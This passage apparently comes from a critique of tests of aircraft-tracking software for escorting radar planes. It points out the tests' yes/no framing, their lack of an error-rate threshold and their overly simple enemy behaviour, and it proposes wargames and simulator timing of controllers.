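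The tests also require yes or no answers to questions that are often matters of degree. For example, the table treats the software's tracks as good enough without setting an error rate at which they would stop being so. The enemy is also unusually easy to defend against, because the contacts all fly straight in from one direction at a constant speed. A real opponent might send two aircraft to draw the wingmen away and attack from the other side. CNAS recommends wargames that try different escorts for radar aircraft, and a red team would probably find that weakness quickly.

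The controller's 15 and 75 seconds are the most useful numbers to replace with measured ones. Researchers could time both in a simulator, as long as they didn't warn the controllers that one of the contacts might be an airliner.
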